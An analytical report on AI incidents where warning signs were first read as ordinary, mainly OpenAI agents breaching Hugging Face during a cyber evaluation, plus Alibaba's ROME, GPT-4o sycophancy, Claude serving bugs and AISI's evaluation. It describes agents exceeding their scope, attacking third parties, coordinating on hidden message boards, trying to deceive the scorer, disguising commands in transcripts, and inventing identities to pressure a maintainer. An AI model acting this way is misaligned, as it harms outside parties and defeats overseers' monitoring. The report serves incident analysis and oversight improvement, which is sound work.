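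On June 27, the alert worked and staff investigated it. They found a documented source for the activity that routinely produces hacking, and they let the run continue. This looks more like a dismissed warning than a missed one. The dismissal was a mistake if they took "this is the cyber evaluation" to mean that nothing was wrong. But they may have thought the behaviour was bad but contained, planned to look at it later, or doubted that they had the authority to stop another team's experiment. The outcome would have been the same in each case, so it doesn't show which explanation is right, and OpenAI has not published the ticket.

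A remark by Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, suggests that staff did have a working explanation that later proved wrong. In an August post quoted by WIRED, he wrote that the company had not been aware of the agents' covert communications "at that point" and that the "investigative thesis of that day is wildly different from what we know now". WIRED places the remark beside its account of early July, but the day is not clear from the quoted words, and Stuckey did not say what the thesis was. It could have attributed the activity to a known cause, or it could have been an incomplete account of a break-in.

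OpenAI puts more weight on how staff escalated the early signs. A team had seen message board activity in late May, and responders had connected the board to the June 27 alert. Yet on July 5 and 6, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the board existed or understand the significance of agents communicating. OpenAI's technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. The summary published the same day says they "should have", and acknowledges weaknesses in how the company responded to early signs and passed them on.

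Poor escalation explains July 5 well, when responders had to interpret a break-in without knowing what colleagues had found. It explains June 27 much less well, because the people who advised against stopping the run were the ones who knew about the board. Poor escalation may also result from dismissal, since someone who thinks a signal is an ordinary by-product of a cyber evaluation has no obvious reason to wake a senior colleague.

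In fairness to OpenAI's staff, nobody knew in June what would happen in July. An evaluation meant to measure hacking ability will produce alerts about hacking, and if staff had stopped every run that caused one, they might never have finished the evaluation. To judge how reasonable they were, we would need to know how many similar alerts OpenAI received in those months and how many proved harmless, but OpenAI has not given either figure.

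The software developer Simon Willison wrote on August 8 that he could see how a company might miss a tiny subset of its agents leaving messages in filenames on a package server (Willison (2026)). That would excuse OpenAI for failing to detect the messages, but less than three weeks later the company disclosed that its staff had noticed them twice. Critics also had to revise their views. The blogger thezvi had concluded in *What Happened* that OpenAI only worked out what was going on when the agents crashed the server.

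On the facts now public, the dismissal can be defended as a fair judgement if the port sweep is considered by itself. That defence is much weaker if the sweep is considered together with the message board, the movement through the network and the internet access that another team had seen a month earlier. No single person is known to have had all four facts in June, so poor escalation and a dismissal may both have contributed. Jake Williams, a vice president at the security firm Hunter Strategy, asked WIRED why OpenAI had not watched the tests more closely if it had signs that agents were attacking Artifactory. Closer watching would have been a sensible middle course, because OpenAI could have kept the case open without stopping the run.

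### The repair in July

The July 5 alert led to much more action. Agents had generated so much traffic that Artifactory became unavailable late on July 4. WIRED points out that OpenAI does not explain why the alert came only the next day. After the alert, responders took the server offline, preserved its storage and cancelled the agents' logins. They also blocked the vulnerable route, stopped giving the shared login to new runs, and reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer, JFrog.

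This was a thorough response to a software vulnerability. The vulnerability also fit the evidence responders had gathered, since a flaw that grants administrator rights explains how an unauthorised account was created. But it does not explain why agents had sought administrator rights on a package server.

Evaluations resumed on July 7. Shortly after midnight UTC on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached the internet through Artifactory again by a different route. That afternoon they started a new message board, this time writing messages in folder names.

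The models kept what they had learned after the rebuild erased the old board. The research model that did most of the damage had trained while the first board and the unintended internet access existed. Its training began on June 11, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk by OpenAI staff. OpenAI later reviewed the chain of thought from one of the training runs behind this model and found that, as training went on, agents increasingly probed their surroundings and shared information they should not have. Some of these tactics had earned rewards, which would have made the model more likely to use them again.

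OpenAI's timeline includes three failed attempts on July 6 to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server, although the company does not say who made them. Such failures would be weak evidence that the problem was solved, because the agents could still have been looking for requests that would get through. A better test would have been to give a few agents the same kind of task and watch closely whether they went back to Artifactory.

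OpenAI still did not suspect its own agents when Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. It contacted Hugging Face the next day to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. Two weeks earlier, its agents had controlled a server that could reach the internet, so OpenAI had reason to ask whether they were responsible, even if nothing in the announcement pointed to OpenAI. It took OpenAI three more days to find out, and it did so through a separate alert.

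### Impossible tasks and real misbehaviour

The agents' tasks contained a real artefact. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, or 22%. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved.

A better model might solve some of the 198 unsolved tasks, but ExploitGym acknowledges that some tasks may be impossible, because it is not always easy to tell whether a vulnerability can be exploited. The agents in May had also been stuck on broken tasks, with links they could not open and a missing file. A reviewer who opened any of these transcripts could have written "broken task" and been right.

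A team that finds a broken task behind strange behaviour should become more curious about what else the agent tried, because the artefact can cause the problem, as in the earlier worked example.

The broken tasks also leave much of the agents' behaviour unexplained. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and transcripts for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI. They found that within hours of setting up the July board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. If the agents had only been trying to answer an impossible task, they could have submitted its flag and stopped.

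The agents continued because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents had obtained the flag, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

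This differs from the simpler explanation in OpenAI's technical report, that the agents were trying to find solutions online. Looking up answers is a familiar cause, and OpenAI notes that it is the usual form of cheating in training. It explains why the agents were interested in Hugging Face, but not why they persisted after they had the flags or why they researched how to alter their own transcripts. OpenAI's shorter summary is closer to Wijk and colleagues' view, since it describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the right flag.

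More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in, but a few refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. Agents that did more reasoning were more likely to find the board and take part.

OpenAI's later experiments show more directly that difficult or impossible tasks were not enough on their own to cause the misbehaviour. The company built a test of how often a model compromises outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. Running the test with the system prompt and surrounding software that OpenAI's customers use could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI describes the results as preliminary, and it changed the prompt and the software together, so it is unclear which mattered more.

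### Whether an earlier alert would have changed anything

OpenAI had programs that read models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these evaluations. The company says its current system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

Agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers at 4:38 UTC on July 11. A page at least a day earlier would have reached staff by early July 10, about five hours before an agent posted 14 working Hugging Face credentials on the message board. Staff would have had time to prevent the breach by stopping the evaluation promptly. But the agents would already have been reaching the internet for about two days, unless the page had come much earlier than OpenAI claims.

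The claim is plausible, since the agents were often explicit in their reasoning, but it is hard to assess. OpenAI reviewed past runs knowing what it was looking for, and it had improved its monitor to better find the kinds of behaviour involved in the incident. It does not say how far the deployed system benefited from those changes. It also does not give a false alarm rate. A monitor that flagged half of all cyber evaluations would also have caught this one, but staff would soon have started ignoring it.

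The method may also work less well on newer models. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI researchers and outside experts have warned that Astra, which the company released in September, is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

Even a perfect alert is useful only if someone acts on it. Responders investigated both the June 27 alert, which came two weeks before the breach, and the July 5 alert, which came almost six days before it. The run continued after the first alert. After the second, OpenAI repaired the server and resumed the evaluations two days later.

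An alert based on the agents' reasoning could have given responders evidence that a network alert did not. The port sweep could be explained as an agent doing its assigned exercise, but that would not explain an agent's statement that it was "attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope". However, the agent made that statement during the attack. The earlier reasoning was mostly about the message board and ways to fool the scorer, and the June responders already knew about a board.

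The decision on July 19 shows that staff could act quickly. They began to stop the evaluation about five and a half hours after the alert, before anyone had linked it to Hugging Face. By then the agents had taken control of a cluster of machines in OpenAI's research network and reached its store of passwords and keys, which was far more alarming than a port sweep. An early page would have described milder behaviour, which is easier to attribute to the evaluation. The page would probably have changed the outcome only if responders had also had a different default, such as OpenAI's new expectation that they pause a run when they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

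### What outsiders could examine

The independent investigation by Wijk and colleagues confirms the scale of the incident but not OpenAI's account of its own decisions. They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the July message board, and that around 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so the great majority never used the board. A spot check of a few dozen random transcripts could easily have found very little of this activity.

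The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the scope as June 26 to July 13, but virtually all the transcripts they reviewed dated from July 7 or later. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine July 7 to July 13. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's investigation process. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. As a result, no independent party has reported on what the team in May did with its observation, why staff let the June run continue, or what responders believed on July 5.

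The July findings also have limits. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though they describe the agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

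They also found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised one command as another. All the cases they saw were small. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, but the disagreement matters to anyone who plans to use an agent's transcript to check a harmless explanation. The agents seem to have been trying to deceive the automated scorer, but a human reviewer would have read the same false command.

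Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI admits to 'wiki incident'* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had also been writing to an old German programming wiki in May and June. They made about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names, exchanging information about evaluations and ways around restrictions. OpenAI had known about the posts but had not disclosed them. It said that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour that does not look like a traditional security incident.

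The wiki posts suggest that the Artifactory messages were not peculiar to one server. If staff knew about the wiki by June 27, they had another reason to treat the agents' communication as a problem in its own right. The published accounts do not establish when OpenAI found out, so the posts are better evidence of how the agents behaved than of whether the June decision was reasonable.

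## Other AI cases in which odd behaviour was first read as ordinary

OpenAI has not published what its staff thought the June port sweep meant. Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI have said more about other cases, in which people mistook a real problem for something ordinary or did not look closely enough to see it. Not all of these were strictly dismissals, and in at least one case the final explanation is not much better established than the first.

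### The ROME agent

A team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba trained a model called ROME to carry out programming tasks on its own. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical paper about its training system, describes an incident in a section on safety data. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations coming from the team's training servers. Something was probing the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing large amounts of calculation.

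The team at first treated the alerts as a conventional security incident, such as misconfigured egress controls (the rules on what traffic may leave a network) or a break-in from outside. Only the misconfiguration would have been harmless, so the team was not dismissing the alerts. If its later account is right, its mistake was not considering the agent as a possible cause. A misconfiguration would also have left much unexplained, because it accounts for how mining traffic got out but not why anything on the servers was mining.

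The violations then recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with its own system records and the agent's training traces. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent called tools and ran code, and the model's logs showed it starting the steps that led to the traffic. In the most striking instance, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection made from inside a network to give an outside machine access. The team also found that the agent had used the company's graphics processors for mining. The team says that none of the prompts included a request for tunnelling or mining, and that the tasks required neither.

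The press reported the story in March 2026. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) says the researchers mistook the activity for an ordinary breach before tracing it to the model. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) notes that neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to requests for comment.

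#### Doubts about the attribution

Readers on the forum LessWrong were less sure that the team had identified the right cause. A reply in the discussion thread *sfv's Shortform* suggests that the agent may have installed a malicious software package. A reverse tunnel would be almost useless to an agent already working inside Alibaba Cloud, but very useful to an outside attacker who wanted to explore the network.

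This explanation fits the timestamps just as well, because a malicious package could start work as soon as the agent installed it. It also fits the statement that the agent started the steps that led to the traffic, since installing a package is such a step. An ordinary installation command in the logs would point towards the package, while a command that opened the tunnel or started the miner would point towards the agent. The team had the logs and may well have checked, but its account of the incident includes no commands.

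The timestamp match is also hard to weigh without knowing how often the agent was running code. Suppose there were ten separate alerts. If agents were running code 90% of the time, all ten would coincide with it by chance about 35% of the time. At 10%, the chance would be one in ten billion. The team mentions a statistical analysis of its logs but doesn't give the number of alerts or the share of episodes that set one off.

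It is also not certain that the model was ROME. A reader in *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*, another LessWrong discussion, noticed that the paper describes the behaviour in the part about preparing data, before the part about training. The team used stronger models, including Claude and a large Qwen model, to produce examples for ROME to learn from, so one of those could have been responsible. But the team attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and this suggests that the model was ROME.

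A commenter in the same discussion quotes a post on X and describes it as Alibaba's follow-up. According to the post, a model assigned to investigate abnormal processor use on a server simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process. The commenter offers no evidence that the X account represents Alibaba. If the post is genuine, the mining was still unauthorised, but it was much closer to the assigned task than the paper suggests. The post also doesn't explain the tunnel.

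The person who started the discussion offered a bolder explanation: the model had worked out that money would help it complete its task. The team never says this. It calls the events "instrumental side effects" without defining the phrase, and several readers objected that the post claimed too much. People who read a lot about AI risk readily think of a resource-seeking agent, much as network engineers readily think of a misconfigured firewall, and the first explanation needs testing as much as the second.

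One reader set up a prediction market on whether the AI was responsible. It resolves to "yes" if no significant evidence against the team's account appears, so, as another reader pointed out, a "yes" would not mean anyone had confirmed that account. On the published evidence, the traffic probably started in the agent's sessions, but it is much less clear whether the agent chose to mine.

### The GPT-4o update that felt slightly off

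In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some experienced staff had said before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off. They had talked to it in "vibe checks", sessions the company holds for each new model.

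The warning was vague. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the testers did not explicitly flag it, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version for comparison with the old one. OpenAI decided to launch the update despite what it calls the "subjective flags" of its testers.

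Like a harmless explanation, the good results gave staff a reason to go ahead without finding out what the testers had noticed. But OpenAI does not say that anyone blamed the testers' unease on a known artefact, so this was not quite a dismissal as defined earlier.

Those results could not have shown whether the model had become sycophantic. The A/B test measured whether people liked the model, and people often like being agreed with, so a good result was likely either way. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation that could have detected sycophancy.

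The A/B tests also shared a weakness with the training. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, and OpenAI included the same ratings among its A/B test measures. A model that had learned to win approval would naturally score well on them. OpenAI concedes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and that its A/B tests lacked the right signals.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, staff could see from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as they wanted. They changed its system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

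Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks (Willison (2025)). Interconnects, a blog about AI models, gives a more sympathetic account of the people who had to decide. Odd models are common during development, it can be very hard to say what is wrong with one, and acting on a feeling seems risky when perhaps a hundred or more other signals look fine.

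The testers' complaint deserved more weight if they had rarely called a model "slightly off" when nothing was wrong with it. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, but it does not report what testers thought of the others. If they had complained about all five, their complaint about this one would have meant little. OpenAI now says the testers were "hinting at something important", which may be true, but it made that judgement after the problem was known. Some testers may simply have disliked the new tone.

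The cause is also uncertain. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have made the model more sycophantic when combined. It suspected that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

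### Complaints that looked like ordinary variation

When users complained about Claude in August 2025, Anthropic at first had trouble telling the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. They came from three separate bugs. The first appeared on August 5, when about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer inputs.

A fault that small can easily go unnoticed among ordinary complaints. If 1% of normal answers drew a complaint, and 10% of answers from the wrong servers did, then sending 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers would raise the overall complaint rate only from 1% to 1.07%. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the fault much worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. On the same assumptions, that would have raised the complaint rate to 2.4%, an increase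 that would be hard to miss.

The average also made it hard to see how unevenly the fault affected users. Once a request had gone to the wrong kind of server, later messages in the conversation were likely to go there too, so some people had a bad experience while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted each other. About 30% of Claude Code users in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Two more bugs, introduced on August 25 and 26, added different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not point to any single cause.

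Here the infrastructure fault was the problem, and the harmless explanation was normal variation. In most of the earlier cases, an infrastructure fault was itself the harmless explanation, and it could have hidden a problem with the model. A researcher measuring Claude's capabilities would have considered the strange answers artefacts, but for someone using Claude for work they were bad answers. Tracing odd behaviour to the infrastructure is therefore a good reason to stop investigating the model, but not always a good reason to stop investigating altogether.

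Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made the faults harder to reproduce. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's change because the change looked routine.

#### A correct explanation that hid another bug

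The history of one of the three bugs went back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that Claude sometimes excluded the most probable next token at temperature 0, where it should always choose that token. Engineers added a workaround. They later traced the error to a mismatch in numerical precision. Two parts of the calculation rounded numbers differently, so they could identify different tokens as the most probable.

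That explanation was correct. On August 26, engineers deployed new code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Its behaviour also changed depending on whether debugging tools were on.

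Before August, the workaround had removed the symptom of both bugs, so the engineers had nothing visible to explain. Checking whether the precision mismatch was real would have confirmed it but missed the second bug. They could have found that bug by removing the workaround on a few machines first and comparing the outputs under many configurations, although a bug that disappears when someone tries to observe it might have escaped this test too.

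Anthropic confirmed that this bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5. For Claude Opus 3, it relied on user reports that were consistent with the bug. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the code there too as a precaution. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, records on September 12 that the company had found the root causes and saw no ongoing issues. The corrected routing did not reach the last of the cloud platforms until September 18, though by then very few requests on those platforms were being misrouted.

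### Three incidents that nobody had looked for

The three incidents in Anthropic's cyber evaluations were failures to detect rather than dismissals, as far as anyone has reported.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on July 21, 2026. Anthropic began reviewing its own transcripts on July 23 and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By July 24, only a day after it started looking, it had identified all three incidents, the earliest of which had happened about three months before. Anthropic says that it and Irregular, the partner that ran the test environments, could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, checked every route to the internet before the tests began, and watched the logs as the tests ran.

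#### The model's own explanation

In one of the runs, the model itself made something very like a dismissal. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry. Early in that run, it reasoned that if this was the real internet, publishing the package would be a real attack, which was "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution".

It then dismissed the worry. It did not recognise the certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, and took this as a sign that the environment was fake. It also treated the systems' 2026 date as proof that someone had staged the exercise, but both the authorities and the date were genuine.

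The later-than-expected date and the few unfamiliar organisations did little to show whether the model was in the simulation or on the real internet. A model learns from data collected up to a certain point, and people use it for months or years afterwards, so both are normal on the real internet. The simulation could also have produced them.

Mythos 5 never returned to the question, and it interpreted later evidence the same way. When automated scanners began to install the package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise. Opening an account on the registry had also been long and awkward. Mythos 5 needed an email address, which required a phone number, and it tried and failed to raise money to pay for a number before finding an email provider that did not require one. Anthropic thinks that a human participant would probably have realised by then that the registry was real.

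The model had a strong reason to believe it was in a simulation, because the prompt had ruled out internet access and such exercises deliberately include realistic details. Anthropic calls this belief arguably reasonable for the models in general.

Claude Opus 4.7 did something similar in two of its four runs. It recognised that the company it was attacking was real, but decided that the company must be part of the exercise. This is a more worrying way to explain evidence away, because the model accepted the fact that should have stopped it and then reinterpreted that fact.

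Transcripts like this are hard for monitors to judge because they already contain a harmless explanation. A reviewer who skimmed the Mythos 5 run would have seen the model consider whether the target was real and give reasons to think it was not. A reviewer who also believed the test machines were offline would have had little reason to disagree.

It is uncertain what the models believed, because the main evidence is their written reasoning. Anthropic is the main source for all three incidents. On July 30, it said it was discussing an outside review with METR, which would have access to all the transcripts and some access to the models. A later Anthropic post still described the review as planned.

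### An alert that the UK institute followed up

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident that month, and its staff reacted much faster once alerted. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which seven models made 122 attempts at hacking exercises. On the morning of July 28, security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes.

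They found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub. AISI declared a security incident, and within an hour of the alert it had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. A fuller review found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The Mythos 5 agent had invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the change. According to Scientific American, the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

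A familiar explanation was available here too. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and asked them to break into things. A reviewer could have accurately written "cyber evaluation, internet access permitted" and closed the alert. But Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* points out that agents allowed to use the internet openly have no obvious need to disguise their traffic. The permitted access explained why data was leaving but not why the agents sent it through Tor.

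AISI's staff then looked at what the agent had done and found an answer they could not have got from the network traffic. OpenAI reports that its staff traced the June port sweep to a cyber evaluation, but does not say whether they read the agents' commands. AISI's alert came a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which gave anyone running cyber evaluations a new reason to take odd traffic seriously. That may also have helped AISI's staff, but AISI does not say whether it did.

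The response was quick, but the alert came three days after the agents' activity began on July 25. It came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no system designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. The alert might have come even later, or never, if the agent had not used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions.

SC Media reports that Sinan Can Demir, who was outside the institute, had also recognised the danger and warned the maintainer that the proposed change contained malware. The agent responded by trying to cover its tracks and discredit him from a second account. AISI credits its own monitoring with the discovery, so his warning seems to have protected the project without alerting the people responsible for the agent.

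AISI's tests contained an artefact as well. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise without going beyond its intended scope. AISI checked the runs without the mistake and found that some agents had gone beyond the scope even when they had the instructions they needed. The mistake may have made the behaviour more likely, but it cannot be the whole cause. Without this check, it could easily have been accepted as the full explanation.

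AISI says it is not yet certain when the agents understood they were dealing with real people. It also cannot say how common the behaviour would be elsewhere. It intends to have METR carry out an independent review, but the two organisations were still working out the scope when AISI published its account.

### What made people look again

| Case | First reading | What prompted a closer look | Time until then |
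|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Misconfiguration or outside break-in | More alerts, followed by a comparison with the agent's records | Not published |
| GPT-4o update | A vague concern, outweighed by good test results | Feedback and early use after the launch | Two days after the full release |
| Claude serving bugs | Normal variation in complaints | More frequent and persistent complaints | About three weeks after the first bug |
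| Anthropic's cyber evaluations | None reported | OpenAI's disclosure | About three months after the earliest incident |
| AISI's cyber evaluation | None; staff investigated at once | A kind of traffic that the set-up did not explain | Three days after the activity began |

The table was compiled with hindsight, so it leaves out the mistaken explanations that nobody challenged and the many ordinary explanations that were right. It therefore cannot show how often any of these prompts works.

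Monitors who wait for odd behaviour to recur before reconsidering its cause can miss a problem that happens only once. If the agent had opened only one tunnel, Alibaba's records might still list it as a firewall fault. Repeated alerts are also weak evidence of the cause, since a misconfigured firewall can produce them too. In Anthropic's case, the complaints became hard to ignore partly because an unrelated change had made the first bug worse. Without that change and the two later bugs, a fault affecting 0.8% of requests might have lasted much longer.

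Complaints from outside are useful because users don't know the team's list of usual faults, so they have no ready reason to discount what they see. But complaints arrive only after people have encountered the problem, and only if those people can tell that something is wrong. GPT-4o's users noticed the flattery within days, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not complained because they had not noticed the break-ins.

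Anthropic's transcripts contained the same evidence on July 20 as on July 24, but news from another laboratory changed how likely staff thought such an incident was, and therefore what they searched for. Such news can have this effect very quickly, but it depends on another company having had an incident, discovered it and chosen to publish it. If OpenAI had not disclosed its incident, Anthropic might not have begun its review when it did.

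A second source of data is the only one of these prompts that doesn't require a team to wait for more harm or for news from elsewhere. Alibaba's team could in principle have compared the firewall's timestamps with the agent's records on the first morning, if it was already keeping both, but it did so only after the alerts had returned several times.

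## How to test whether the known cause is the real one

A team that suspects a known cause can usually test it without waiting for more alerts. A full test has seven steps:

1. Write down what the known cause predicts beyond the signal already seen.
2. Name a result that would refute the explanation.
3. Confirm that the cause was present in this run.
4. Remove the cause and run the task again.
5. Introduce the cause where it was absent.
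6. Compare the timing with an independent record.
7. Measure the residual.

Physicists went through nearly all of these steps in one well-documented case. In September 2011, the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, seemed to travel faster than light. The neutrinos came from CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, and covered the roughly 730 km about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have. OPERA's physicists had spent months looking for a fault in their equipment and found none, so they published the result and asked others to check it. CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* quotes the laboratory's research director as saying that the eventual result, that neutrinos travel at the speed of light, was "what we all expected deep down".

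In February 2012, OPERA announced two possible faults in its timing system. A badly connected optical fibre could have made the neutrinos seem early, and an inaccurate oscillator could have made them seem late. Many newspapers reported that a loose wire explained the early arrival. The physicist Strassler disagreed in *Why the Curtain Has Not Fallen on OPERA* (2012), because nobody yet knew how large either effect had been during the experiment.

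### Predictions and refuting results

Writing down what you would expect to see if the known cause were responsible takes a few minutes, and doing it before you check makes it harder to decide afterwards that any result fits. The prediction should be something you would not also expect from a real problem. In the invented sandbox case, an open route would fit either explanation. But if an installer was responsible, the connection should have gone to the installer's usual server just after the agent ran an installation command. The installer explanation fails if the agent had already tried several other addresses.

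A prediction can also fail because the team assumed something false. Strassler expected a badly connected fibre to move over three years, for instance when somebody jostled it during maintenance, so OPERA's result should have varied from year to year. The result did not vary, which was a good reason to keep investigating. But dropping the explanation would have been a mistake, because the fibre turned out not to have moved.

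### Whether the cause was present

In December 2011, OPERA's physicists measured how long a timing signal took to travel through the 8.3 km fibre. The signal took 73.2 nanoseconds longer than in 2006, according to *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011), which the collaboration later corrected to account for the faults.

This confirmed that the fibre was faulty in December 2011, but not that it had been faulty when the neutrinos arrived. An engineer who inspects a firewall the day after an alert has the same difficulty, because someone may have repaired or broken it since the alert. A record made during the run is much better evidence of whether the fault was present then.

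### Removing the cause

When the physicists reconnected the fibre properly, the extra delay disappeared. The bad connection had therefore caused the delay, but they still had to repeat the neutrino measurement to find out whether the delay had caused the anomaly.

OPERA had already repeated the measurement once, in late 2011, using much shorter pulses from CERN. About 20 neutrinos arrived, early by the same amount as before. This ruled out an error in timing the beam's departure, but the timing signals had passed through the same faulty fibre, and a rerun that leaves a fault in place will reproduce the error it causes. In May 2012, after OPERA had improved its timing system, the neutrinos arrived 0.6 nanoseconds early, according to the follow-up paper, also called *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012). The statistical error was 0.4 nanoseconds and the systematic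 error 3.0, so the result was consistent with the speed of light.

If an AI agent's anomaly disappears after the team repairs a suspected fault, this shows at most that the fault was necessary. The anomaly may have needed both the fault and a badly behaved agent, and the repair does not change the agent. The agent may also act differently because it recognises a test, or because someone has updated the model or the prompt since the first run. The team should therefore change only the suspected cause, and run the task just as many times with that cause still in place. If the anomaly does not return in those runs either, the team has not reproduced it and cannot tell whether the repair had any effect.

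#### How many clean reruns are enough

Agents behave partly at random, so a few reruns without the unusual behaviour prove little. If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of runs, the chance of not seeing it in *n* independent reruns is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a behaviour that occurs in 2% of runs, there is a 36% chance that it won't appear in any of 50 reruns.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance that 50 reruns are all clean | Reruns needed to bring that chance below 5% |
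|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 5% | 7.7% | 59 |
| 2% | 36% | 149 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |

Dividing 3 by the rate gives a quick approximation of the last column. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that the repaired fault was the whole cause and a 50% chance that the agent still misbehaves in 2% of runs. The probability that the agent still misbehaves falls to 27% after 50 clean reruns and to about 5% after 149.

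Teams rarely know the rate in advance. If they have seen a behaviour once in 50 runs, the obvious estimate is 2%, but the data are also compatible with a rate as low as 0.05%, which would require about 5,900 reruns. The 2% estimate is also likely to be too high, since they are only looking at this behaviour because it happened. They may need fewer reruns if they can restart the agent from a saved point just before the odd action, where the behaviour may be much more common.

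### Introducing the cause

OPERA's physicists also deliberately screwed the fibre's connectors in wrongly and measured an extra delay of about 74 nanoseconds, so a bad connection could produce a delay of the right size.

To test a firewall fault in the same way, a team could reproduce the faulty firewall rule on a spare cluster and run only the software installer. If the installer makes the same connections, the fault and the installer are enough to produce the signal. Running the suspect agent on the spare cluster would be a weaker test, because a problem with the agent could also cause the connections.

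Recreating a fault on purpose shows what it can do, but not what it did in the original run. Engineers may cause more damage than the original fault did. In February 2012, the OPERA team knew that the fibre could have shifted the timing by up to 100 nanoseconds, but not how large the shift had been.

### Comparing independent records

The missing figure came from LVD, a second detector in the same underground laboratory, about 160 metres from OPERA. Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012), in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, used 306 muons, particles from cosmic rays, that had passed through OPERA and then LVD. The time difference between the two detectors, which should have stayed constant, shifted by 73 nanoseconds, give or take 9, in August 2008 and shifted back in December 2011. LVD's clocks had remained stable, so the fault was in OPERA.

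This also answered Strassler's objection, because the shift had been steady throughout the years of neutrino measurements. The physicists had originally compared the two detectors to study cosmic-ray showers, so the data existed before anyone suspected the fibre.

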